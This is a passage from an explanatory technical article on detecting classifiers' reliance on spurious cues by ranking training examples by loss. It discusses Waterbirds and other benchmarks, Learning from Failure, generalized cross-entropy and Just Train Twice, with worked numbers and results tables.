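# Finding inputs on which a model relies on spurious cues by ranking training examples by loss

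## Spurious cues, groups and loss

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph. It learns from training examples, which are inputs that already have labels. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as the water behind the bird. Training labels do not include the reasons they are correct, so a model can reach high accuracy by using such a cue. The core feature is the one the task is about (the bird), and a shortcut is a decision rule that uses the cue instead. Several methods search for shortcuts through a model's errors. A researcher trains a model, ranks the training examples by the model's loss (its penalty for error) on each one, and treats those with the highest loss as the ones on which the cue fails.

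The same problem goes by several names. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour", named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reacting to the questioner's face. According to the survey, whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. For someone sorting the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the spurious cue. A cue can be spurious even if it accompanies the label in every training example.

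Some of these correlations exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time on water), while others come from how people collected the data, for example when only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature. A model can use either kind as a shortcut, but a shortcut based on a real-world correlation will probably keep working on most inputs after deployment, which makes it harder to notice.

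### Waterbirds and its four groups

The standard example is an artificial one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set about 95% of the birds of each type stand against the matching background. The result, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures:

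- 3,498 landbirds on land
- 184 landbirds on water
- 56 waterbirds on land
- 1,057 waterbirds on water

Each line is a group, meaning all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious cue. The first and last groups hold the aligned examples, on which the cue points to the recorded label. The 240 pictures in the other two groups are conflicting examples, on which the cue points to a wrong label. (Many papers use the terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting", from *Learning from Failure* by Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020.) A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures (95%) correctly.

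Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training set, which does little to make a model perform better than this on the rare groups. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training examples, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose barely more than one point of average accuracy.

For this reason, researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% on average on the Waterbirds test set and 60.0% on its worst group. To measure accuracy on the rare groups, they had to build a test set that, unlike the training set, shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water. It therefore contains 642 waterbirds on land, against 56 in training. The 97.3% average weights the groups by their training proportions, so the balanced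 test set does not lower it.

The same model had 100% accuracy on every group of training pictures, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A model with enough capacity can memorize such pictures, fitting each one by rules that do not carry over to others. This is a problem for any method that ranks by training loss, because the loss on the conflicting examples is no longer high once the model has memorized them. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, accuracy on the worst training group was 7.1%.

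### Four pictures in order of loss

Loss is the penalty for one prediction. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. It has no upper limit, so a confident error gets a far larger penalty than a hesitant one.

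With two labels, a model misclassifies an example when it gives the recorded label a probability below one half, which means a loss above 0.69. The error set, the training examples that the model misclassifies, therefore consists of every example ranked above that threshold. With three labels the threshold is slightly less exact, because the recorded label can be the most probable one with a probability just above one third, so only a loss above 1.10 guarantees an error.

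Researchers train a reference model only to score or sort the examples, not to use it for the task. Suppose that a reference model for Waterbirds looks only at the background, and gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training pictures with that background. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, report that 98.4% of the training pictures with a land background show landbirds and 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds. Ranked by loss, four imagined pictures would then be in the following order.

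| Picture | Recorded label | Probability given to that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull in a bamboo forest | waterbird | 0.0158 | 4.15 |
| Woodpecker over a lake | landbird | 0.148 | 1.91 |
| Pelican on the ocean | waterbird | 0.852 | 0.16 |
| Sparrow in a broadleaf forest | landbird | 0.984 | 0.02 |

The two conflicting pictures lie above the line at 0.69 and the two aligned ones below it. Over the whole training set, the 240 conflicting pictures are 5% of the data but would account for about 72% of the summed loss. In this ideal case for the method, the model has learned nothing about birds, every recorded label is right, and the ranking separates the two kinds of example perfectly.

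The ranking also depends on how common each class is. The pelican's loss is ten times the sparrow's, even though each bird appears on the background that matches its class. This is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, so a water background is weaker evidence for a waterbird than a land background is for a landbird.

### The two ends of the ranking

The model in the table relies on the background equally for all four pictures, so ranking them by loss sorts them only by whether the background happened to give the right answer. Loss is high where the cue fails and low where it succeeds. Most of the inputs on which the model relies on a spurious cue are in the low-loss part of the ranking, where people don't usually look for problems.

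Picking the examples with the lowest loss does not isolate those on which the model relies on a spurious cue either. In the pelican example, suppose that a second model recognises the bill and ignores the ocean, while a third recognises the ocean and ignores the bill. If both give "waterbird" a probability of 0.99, both have a loss of 0.01. A model can have a low loss on an aligned example because it uses a shortcut, or because the example is easy without one. In a real training set the two cases are mixed, and loss alone cannot separate them.

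The high-loss end is more informative, but not every example there conflicts with the cue. Nam and colleagues found the expected gap between conflicting and aligned examples only where the cue was easier to learn than the core feature, in which case the network learned it early in training. Loss can also be high because the label is wrong or rare, the input is of a rare kind, the picture is hard for any model (and perhaps for people), or the model had too little data to learn the core feature. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds itself contains incorrect labels. If the pelican's recorded label were "landbird", its loss under the background model would be 1.91, the same as that of the woodpecker over the lake.

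### CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and Colored MNIST

Four other data sets recur in the tests of these methods.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The usual task is to tell whether the person is blond, and gender is the spurious cue. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious cue is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, which is common in contradictions. The smallest of the six groups holds the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence has such a word but follows from the first.

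In the version of CivilComments that *WILDS* (2020) made into a benchmark, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious cue is the mention of a demographic identity (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or white). Some researchers merge the eight identities into one cue, which gives four groups. The smallest contains the 12,731 toxic comments that mention none of the identities. Other researchers pair each identity with each label, which gives sixteen overlapping groups.

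Colored MNIST adds colour to a standard set of handwritten digits. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour, red or green, agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Nam and colleagues' version keeps all ten digits as labels and pairs each with its own colour in 95% to 99.5% of the 60,000 training images. At 99.5%, only about 300 images conflict with this pairing, or roughly three for each mismatched pair of digit and colour.

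The gap between average and worst-group accuracy appears in the natural data as well as in the artificial pictures. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM models reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. *WILDS* reports 92.2% and 56.0% on CivilComments with sixteen groups. A worst-group figure for CivilComments means little without the number of groups, so LaBonte and colleagues leave other researchers' results out of their comparison.

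All of these datasets are old by machine learning standards but still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) has results on Colored MNIST, CelebA, Waterbirds and a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) has results for the worst of the sixteen groups in CivilComments.

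The cues differ a good deal in strength, and the pattern in Waterbirds does not hold for all of them. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so a model that used gender alone, as the model in the table used the background, would call nobody blond. Its loss would be high on blond men (3.9), as desired, but also on blond women (1.4), whom *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) counts among the groups for which the correlation holds. Both groups would end up in the error set, blond women because blond hair is rare.

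CivilComments is even further from the ideal case. Comments that mention an identity are toxic 16% of the time, compared with 8% for other comments. The practical worry is that a model will mark harmless comments as toxic because they mention, say, a religion. But if a model used only the mention, a harmless comment that mentions an identity would have a loss of 0.18, near the bottom of the ranking and below every toxic comment. Real classifiers also use the other words in the comment, so their rankings will differ, but the example suggests that when a cue is weak, the examples of most concern can rank well below the top.

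In the two-colour version of Colored MNIST, an image can have a high loss even if the model doesn't rely on a spurious cue. *Invariant Risk Minimization* flips a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit predicts the recorded label only 75% of the time and colour predicts it better. A model that ignored colour would still have a high loss on the quarter of the images whose labels were flipped.

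### Retraining, cleaning and auditing

The same impurity in a ranking can be harmless or serious, depending on what the ranking is for. Researchers have used rankings by loss to retrain a better model, clean a data set and audit a model.

In retraining, the researcher uses the reference model to rank the examples and then discards it. The researcher upweights the high-loss examples when training a second model, either by giving them a larger weight or by repeating them in the training data. For the second model to improve, conflicting examples need only be more common near the top of the ranking than in the data as a whole. A few wrong labels or blurred pictures among the high-loss examples will do limited damage. The measure of success is the second model's worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on at least a small part of the data.

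Data cleaning, by contrast, treats a high loss as a sign of label noise (wrong labels), and the person cleaning wants to correct or delete the examples at the top of the ranking. Conflicting examples are false alarms here, and deleting them can do harm. In the ideal Waterbirds ranking, deleting every example with a loss above 0.69 would remove all 240 conflicting pictures and no others. The background would then predict the label perfectly, so the next model could fit the training labels without learning anything about birds.

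An auditor wants to know why a model already in use makes errors. The auditor doesn't retrain the model, so there is no later gain in accuracy to justify a rough guess about the cause. The auditor also needs a trustworthy label for every input in the ranking, because the loss is computed from the label. Liu and colleagues mention an auditing method from 2019 that searches for whole groups with high loss and then adjusts the model's outputs to reduce the differences between groups. Such a search can show where a model does badly, but not why. A high loss on the gull in the bamboo forest could come from a background shortcut, a wrong label or too few gulls in the training data. To tell these apart, the auditor would have to check the label, paste the gull onto a lake and run the model again.

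## Learning from Failure (2020): a network trained to be biased

The losses of the four bird pictures came from an imagined model that looked only at the background. A real network trained in the ordinary way also learns something about the birds, so its loss on some conflicting pictures is lower than that of a model that uses only the background. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam and colleagues therefore trained a reference network to depend on the cue as heavily as possible, and used its loss to weight each example when training another network. They didn't need to label the cue or know what it was, but it had to be easier to learn than the core feature.

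### Harmful and harmless cues

That condition came from an experiment on the ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, in which 99% of the training images had the colour paired with their digit. The test images showed every digit equally often in every colour. A network trained to predict the digit reached 50.34% accuracy on them, compared with 96.41% for one trained on data without the correlation. A network trained to predict the colour, with the digit as the spurious cue, reached 99.97%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it reduced accuracy only when the network was trained to predict the digit.

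The pattern was the same on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object, in which most photographs of each kind have the same sort of image damage, such as fog or pixelation. Accuracy at naming the object was 22.72% with the correlation and 80.00% without it, while accuracy at naming the damage hardly changed (98.34% with and 99.62% without). Nam and colleagues call a cue malignant if it lowers accuracy on data without the correlation, and benign if it does not.

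*Learning from Failure* attributes the drop in accuracy to colour being easier to learn than shape. The experiment cannot establish this on its own, because its only measure of ease is that same drop. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measured ease separately in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, using "prediction depth", the number of layers a network needs before a simple classifier reading each layer's output settles on its final answer. In an 18-layer image network, the average depth was 2.2 for telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, 3.9 for coats and dresses, and 6.8 for aeroplanes and cars.

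They then stacked pairs of pictures, with the core feature at the bottom and a cue on top that agreed with the label in every training example. To test the trained network, they blanked out the top half. Accuracy was still 98.95% when aeroplanes and cars were the cue for coats and dresses, but fell to 50.75%, the level of guessing, when the digits were the cue. On test data that kept the correlation, accuracy was above 99% in both cases, so it did not reveal the network's reliance on the digits.

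A model does not always rely entirely on the easier cue. With a white patch as the cue for the two digits, accuracy after blanking varied widely across four runs, averaging 68.78%.

Whether a cue is easy also depends on the model. Murali and colleagues give the example of digit images in which the position of a white patch shows whether the digit is odd or even. An ordinary fully connected network can use this cue, but a network that ignores position cannot. A reference model can therefore rank examples by a cue that a deployed model with a different architecture does not use.

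### The loss curves

Nam and colleagues also tracked the loss during training. With a harmful cue, the loss on aligned examples fell quickly to nearly zero. The loss on conflicting examples rose at first and started to fall only when the aligned loss was close to zero. With a harmless cue, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

We would expect this rise if the network learns the cue first. If most red images show a 3, the network becomes more confident that red means 3, and it assigns a lower probability to the correct label of a red 7. Once it fits nearly all the aligned images, they contribute little to further training, and most of the remaining error comes from images like the red 7. The network then reduces the loss on these too, either by learning the shapes of the digits or by memorizing individual images. Ranking by loss therefore separates these images from the aligned ones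 most clearly early in training.

Networks can also learn easy cues early in training on natural data. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts the label but is not a sign of the disease itself. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions for many images were already fixed in its early layers, and heat maps showed that these layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks.

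The finished network separated patients from healthy people much better when the patients had a drain (an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than when they did not (0.74). If a network reaches its answer in the early layers, that is only grounds for suspicion, because the task could also be easy. Murali and colleagues were suspicious because radiologists find this task hard.

### Generalized cross-entropy

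*Learning from Failure* trains two networks side by side, a biased one and a debiased one. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Update the biased network with a loss that favours examples it already gets right.
3. Compare the two networks' cross-entropy losses on each example to obtain a weight.
4. Update the debiased network with ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by these weights.

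The biased network's loss is generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, it becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient of the generalized loss, which determines how strongly an example changes the network, is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. Nam and colleagues used q = 0.7, which gives the following values.

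| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Share of the gradient kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.37 | 0.04 |

An untrained network with ten labels gives each label a probability of about 0.1, so at first every example keeps about the same share of its gradient. Once the network begins to learn the cue, aligned examples have a high p and keep most of their gradient, while conflicting examples have a low p and lose most of theirs. Training therefore does less and less to correct the errors on conflicting examples. This means generalized cross-entropy strengthens whatever the network learned first. If that was the core feature, the network will become biased towards examples in which the core feature is easy to see.

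Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) designed the formula to reduce the effect of wrong labels on training, in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. Cross-entropy puts the most emphasis on examples whose recorded label gets a low probability from the network, and many of these may be mislabelled. Setting q = 1 removes the extra emphasis but makes training very slow. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, their network reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data with q = 1, whereas it reached 39.92% in seven passes with cross-entropy. They recommended a value of q between 0 and 1.

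Nam and colleagues took the formula and the value of q from this work, but they valued the examples whose recorded labels had low probability. Like a ranking by loss, the formula uses only the probability of the recorded label, so it cannot distinguish examples that conflict with the spurious cue from mislabelled ones.

The debiased network's accuracy depended heavily on the loss used to train the biased network. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy, the debiased network reached 49.90% on Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images, no better than ordinary training (50.34%). With generalized cross-entropy, it reached 74.01%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the figures were 25.15% and 41.37%. The biased network trained with ordinary cross-entropy had partly learned the digits as well as the colours, which made it a poor reference. The one trained with generalized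 cross-entropy did little better than guessing on conflicting examples.

### Weighting examples by relative loss

The weight of an example in training the debiased network is W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D), where CE_B and CE_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the debiased network. Suppose a conflicting example has losses of 2.3 and 0.5, and an aligned example has losses of 0.05 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.82 and 0.09, so the conflicting example counts about nine times as much.

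Dividing by the sum makes the weight depend on the biased network's loss relative to the debiased network's. A picture too blurred for either network to classify, with a loss of 2.3 on both, gets a weight of 0.5, which is more than five times the aligned example's weight but less than the conflicting one's. The division limits the picture's weight only while the debiased network also fails on it. If the debiased network memorizes the picture, CE_D falls and the weight rises towards 1.

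The ratio is also unstable when both losses are small. Losses of 0.002 and 0.001 give a weight of 0.67, even though both networks give the right answer a probability close to 1. Nam and colleagues used a moving average of each example's loss to keep training stable. *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) says that Learning from Failure also divides each loss by the largest loss in its class.

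They replaced W with a simpler weight, (1 − p)^q, where p comes only from the biased network. In their own system, on Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned images, the simpler weight gave 71.63% and W gave 64.17%. The exact form of W therefore does not seem essential, although their system also differed from the original system in other ways.

### Results in 2020 and a later re-run

In Nam and colleagues' hardest setting, 99.5% of the training images were aligned. Learning from Failure raised accuracy on test data without the correlation from ordinary training's 35.34% to 63.39% on Colored MNIST, and from 17.93% to 31.66% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group, reached 59.67% and 29.26%. On the hair-colour task in CelebA, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on conflicting examples from 52.52% to 81.24%, slightly below group DRO's 83.40%.

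"Learning from Failure" also introduced a data set of six actions, each shown in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall. The test pictures showed the same actions elsewhere, and accuracy on them rose from 51.85% to 62.98%. This gain is harder to interpret because the training set was meant to contain only typical places, so it had few if any conflicting pictures to upweight. Giving more weight to hard examples may have helped for some other reason.

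Vandenhirtz and colleagues reran the method on Colored MNIST, generating new data for each run instead of changing only the networks' starting weights. The table shows percentage accuracy on test data without the correlation.

| Aligned share of training images | Ordinary training, Nam and colleagues | *Learning from Failure*, Nam and colleagues | Ordinary training, Vandenhirtz and colleagues | *Learning from Failure*, Vandenhirtz and colleagues |
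|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 35.34 | 63.39 | 43.70 | 60.42 |
| 99% | 50.34 | 74.01 | 59.41 | 68.91 |
| 98% | 62.29 | 80.48 | 73.28 | 76.97 |
| 95% | 77.63 | 85.39 | 85.48 | 81.18 |

In the re-run, the method still gave a large gain where conflicting images were very rare. At 95% aligned, however, the original gain of almost eight points became a loss of about four. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tested a training set with only 80% aligned images, on which ordinary training reached 94.92% and *Learning from Failure* 70.18%. They suggest that colour was probably no longer easier to learn than the digit there. Applying the method to a model without a harmful shortcut can therefore make the model much worse.

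### A mathematical account of the early gap

The re-run suggests that the ease of a cue depends partly on how often it is right. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition of this kind for a task with two labels. Let a be the aligned share of the training data, s the strength of the cue and c the strength of the core feature. The network learns the cue faster at the start if

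s(2a − 1) > c.

The factor 2a − 1 is the aligned share minus the conflicting share, because aligned examples push the network towards using the cue and conflicting examples push it away. In Waterbirds, where a is 0.95, the factor is 0.9, so the background has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird. At 80% aligned, the factor is 0.6 and the cue must be 1.67 times as strong. At 50%, the factor is zero and no cue is strong enough. Colored MNIST in the re-run has ten labels, so these numbers do not apply to it exactly, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues found a trend in the same direction.

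The argument uses the margin, which is positive when the network favours the recorded label and negative when it favours the other one. At a margin of zero, both labels have a probability of one half and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Every example starts with a margin of zero, averaged over random starting weights. Learning the core feature then raises the margin of every example at a rate of c/2. Learning the cue raises the margin of aligned examples and lowers that of conflicting ones, both at a rate of s(2a − 1)/2.

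For example, with s = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.95, the margin of an aligned example initially rises at a rate of 1.4, while that of a conflicting example falls at a rate of 0.4. For some time after the start, the loss at the average margin is therefore below log 2 for every aligned example and above log 2 for every conflicting one. The increase in loss on conflicting examples matches the initial rise in the loss curves of Nam and colleagues. Log 2 is also the threshold for the error set, so in this idealized case the early error set would consist of exactly the conflicting examples.

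The proof depends on strong assumptions. Fazla and Hashemi treat the network as infinitely wide, which makes it train like a much simpler, linearized model. They also assume that separate sets of parameters handle the cue and the core feature, whereas a real image network uses the same filters for the bird and the background. In the simplest version, neither the cue nor the core feature varies in strength from picture to picture. The result doesn't establish how long the early period lasts, and it concerns an average over starting weights, so a single network may sort some examples incorrectly.

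A more general version lets the strengths of the cue and the core feature vary between pictures. A conflicting example's margin then falls only if its cue is strong enough relative to its core feature. The loss on a picture of an unmistakable gull in front of a faint bamboo forest could fall from the start, so an early ranking would miss it.

An experiment on a real network provides some support. Fazla and Hashemi trained a 50-layer network on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for landbirds on land, using the full pictures, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The response to the backgrounds reached its final level much sooner than the response to the birds. They also report that the condition predicted the behaviour of a linear model on artificial data, but they built those data to satisfy the assumptions, so this result is weak evidence about real networks.

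### Separate scores for the cue and the core feature

If the cue dominates the loss, a single loss is a poor measure of how difficult the core feature is. For example, an unusual landbird in a forest can have a lower loss than a common one over a lake. Fazla and Hashemi therefore give every training example two scores, one for the difficulty of the cue and one for the difficulty of the core feature.

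The cue score is an example's average loss while a biased network trains for a tenth of the usual number of passes through the data. After each pass, the weight of every example becomes exp(−loss/median loss). An example with almost no loss has a weight near 1, one at the median has 0.37, and one at five times the median has less than 0.01. This has a similar effect to generalized cross-entropy, because examples that the network already fits count for more in the next pass.

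They then freeze the biased network and train a core network, adding the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to the core network's outputs. The core network has little left to learn where the cue already gives the right answer, because the combined prediction is good, but it has to outweigh the cue where the cue gives the wrong answer. The core score is the average loss of the core network alone. A conflicting picture should have a high cue score whether its bird is common or unusual. An unusual bird on its usual background should have a low cue score and a high core score, which distinguishes it from the easy pictures that are also at the bottom of an ordinary ranking.

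To check whether the cue scores measure what they should, Fazla and Hashemi compared them with losses from networks trained only on the backgrounds or only on the birds. The scores had a cosine similarity (1 means identical up to scale) of 0.823 with the background losses and 0.568 with the bird losses. When they instead trained the biased network with generalized cross-entropy, the loss used in *Learning from Failure*, at q = 0.7, the similarities were 0.769 and 0.637. By this measure, their weighting isolated the background somewhat better, though neither method isolated it completely.

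They used the scores to choose a small training set. For Waterbirds they kept 10% of the data, about 480 pictures. They split the pictures into two clusters by their losses under the biased network. They first took pictures from the cluster with high cue scores, then filled the remaining places with pictures from the other cluster, spread across the full range of core scores. An ordinary network trained on this selection reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.91%, compared with 81.15% for one trained on all the data with the two classes weighted equally. Average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83%. Both networks trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller set did not shorten the final training.

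A single score was enough to get much of the gain on Waterbirds. Choosing the 10% of pictures with the largest errors under one briefly trained network gave 88.13%. When Fazla and Hashemi used the true group labels to pick out the conflicting pictures, the core score did not help in filling the remaining places. Filling them by core score gave 92.06%, and filling them at random gave 92.67%.

The single ranking was much less reliable on the other data. On UrbanCars-B, which has pictures of urban and country cars on matching or mismatched backgrounds, the top 10% of a single ranking gave a worst-group accuracy of 28.53%, compared with 66.00% from training on all the data and 84.27% from the selection based on two scores.

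## Just Train Twice (2021): retraining on the first model's errors

Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, also relies on a single ranking, which comes from an ordinary ERM model that they stop training early. Unlike Nam and colleagues, they do not bias this reference model on purpose. They use its output only to sort the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it does not.

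### The two training runs

The method has four steps:

1. Train a reference model by ERM for T passes through the data.
2. Collect this model's error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second model on the new set by ERM.

The second run therefore minimizes

λ × (total loss on the error set) + (total loss on all other examples).

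With λ = 1, this is ordinary ERM. A picture with a loss of 0.7 gets the same λ copies as one with a loss of 4, because the number of copies depends only on whether the loss is above the threshold.

Liu and colleagues chose T and λ separately for each data set: 60 passes and 100 copies on Waterbirds, one pass and 50 copies on CelebA, and two passes and six copies on both MultiNLI and CivilComments. The first model has to stop training before it fits all the training data, because otherwise the error set would be empty. Sixty passes is still early on Waterbirds because the learning rate was very low and a strong penalty kept the weights small. When they varied T between 20 and 100 on Waterbirds, the second model's worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 passes and lower on either side.

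### Group DRO as the yardstick

Liu and colleagues compared Just Train Twice with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which needs a group label for every training example. Group DRO minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses instead of the average loss over all examples. The version by Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss at each step, and scales each example's effect on the network by its group's weight.

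Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss, which achieves little if the network can memorize the training set, because every group's loss is then close to zero. On CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%.

Sagawa and colleagues also added a term C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. Small groups have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, and the term gives them more weight in training. It is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

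### Worst-group accuracy in 2021

The table shows the worst-group test accuracy, in percent, that Liu and colleagues reported in 2021. They took the group DRO figures for the first three data sets from Sagawa and colleagues and trained their own group DRO model for CivilComments. The last column is the share of the gap between ERM and group DRO that Just Train Twice closed.

| Data set | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Gap closed |
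|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 48% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 95% |

The last column averages 75%, which agrees with the revised paper. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 85%, and the talk's slides give 73%, based on slightly different accuracies.

The share of the gap that Just Train Twice closed varied widely, from less than half on MultiNLI to nearly all on CivilComments. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels on CivilComments does about as well as group DRO. Average accuracy fell on all four data sets, by a mean of 4.2 points and by 7.6 on CelebA (from 95.6% to 88.0%).

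Liu and colleagues tuned the ERM model's settings, including when to stop training, for worst-group accuracy, so it is a stronger baseline than the one that reached 60.0% on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' work. They don't report how much results vary across repeated runs. LaBonte and colleagues list a later CelebA result for Just Train Twice of 75.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so a difference of a few points on that data set means little.

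### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues examined the error set using the group labels, which the method does not use. They defined the worst group as the one on which the ERM model had the lowest test accuracy. Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to this group, and recall is the share of the group that is in the error set.

| Data set | Worst group | Share of training data | Precision | Recall |
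|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

In every data set, the reference model's error set contains most of the worst group, which is two to sixteen times as common there as in the training data. But other examples make up at least four-fifths of each error set.

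We can reconstruct the remaining examples from each group's "enrichment", which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. On Waterbirds, a recall of 87.5% means 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. If those 49 are 19.1% of the error set, the set has about 257 pictures. Multiplying each group's enrichment by its share of the training data gives the following breakdown.

| Group | Training pictures | Enrichment | Share of error set | Approximate number in error set |
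|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 53% | 136 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.97 | 27% | 68 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15.92 | 19% | 49 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 1% | 4 |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the cue points to the right label. The set also misses 123 of the 240 conflicting pictures, and nearly all of the missed pictures are landbirds on water. The imagined background-only model's error set would have included all 240.

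### Why waterbirds on water are in the error set

Liu and colleagues suggest that these pictures are there because the waterbird label is rare. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in the training set, so a model that has learned these proportions needs evidence stronger than 3.3 to 1 to classify a bird as a waterbird. An unmistakable ocean is strong enough evidence, because a water background is 19 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds.

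Suppose instead that the water is hard to make out and favours "waterbird" by only 3 to 1. The model then gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.48, so the picture goes into the error set. A landbird in front of an equally indistinct forest gets a probability of 0.91 for its label and stays out. When the evidence is weak, the model makes errors on the rare label but not on the common one, which fits the four landbirds on land in the table.

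Liu and colleagues' slides support this explanation with a few selected photographs. Water is prominent in the photographs of waterbirds on water that the reference model classified correctly, but not in those it misclassified. These examples don't establish how often the explanation holds. If it does hold, some of these errors come from the model's reliance on the background, because little water is visible even though the group label records a water background.

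### The error sets of CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

The same calculation for CelebA gives an error set of about 14,000 pictures, of which 76% are blond women and 9% are blond men. Blond women count as aligned examples, but only 15% of the people in the training set are blond. After one pass through the data, the reference model misclassified nearly half of the blond women and almost all of the blond men.

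The remaining 14% or so are dark-haired people. According to the breakdown, these are mostly men, even though the ERM model was more accurate on dark-haired men (99.3%) than on dark-haired women (95.1%). The paper may have swapped the two rows by mistake.

On MultiNLI, the reference model misclassified about 30% of the training pairs. About 96% of these errors lack the spurious cue, a negation word in the second sentence. About 3% conflict with the cue because they have a negation word but are not contradictions. Most of the errors that don't conflict with the cue are probably pairs that the model had not yet learned to classify after two passes.

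On CivilComments, the error set is almost the same as the set of toxic comments. Toxic comments that mention an identity are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, while harmless comments that mention one are at most 0.09 times as common. The error set also contains about 11% of the training data, which matches the proportion of toxic comments. The reference model apparently classified nearly every comment as harmless.

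Six copies of each error then raise the share of toxic comments from 11% to a little over 40%, so Just Train Twice roughly balances the two labels here. This explains why label balancing alone does comparably well. The main practical concern is harmless comments that mention an identity, and the error set contains almost none of them. The 95% in the results table is therefore poor evidence that high loss identifies the comments on which the mention of an identity misleads the model.

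### Why such a mixed set still improves the second model

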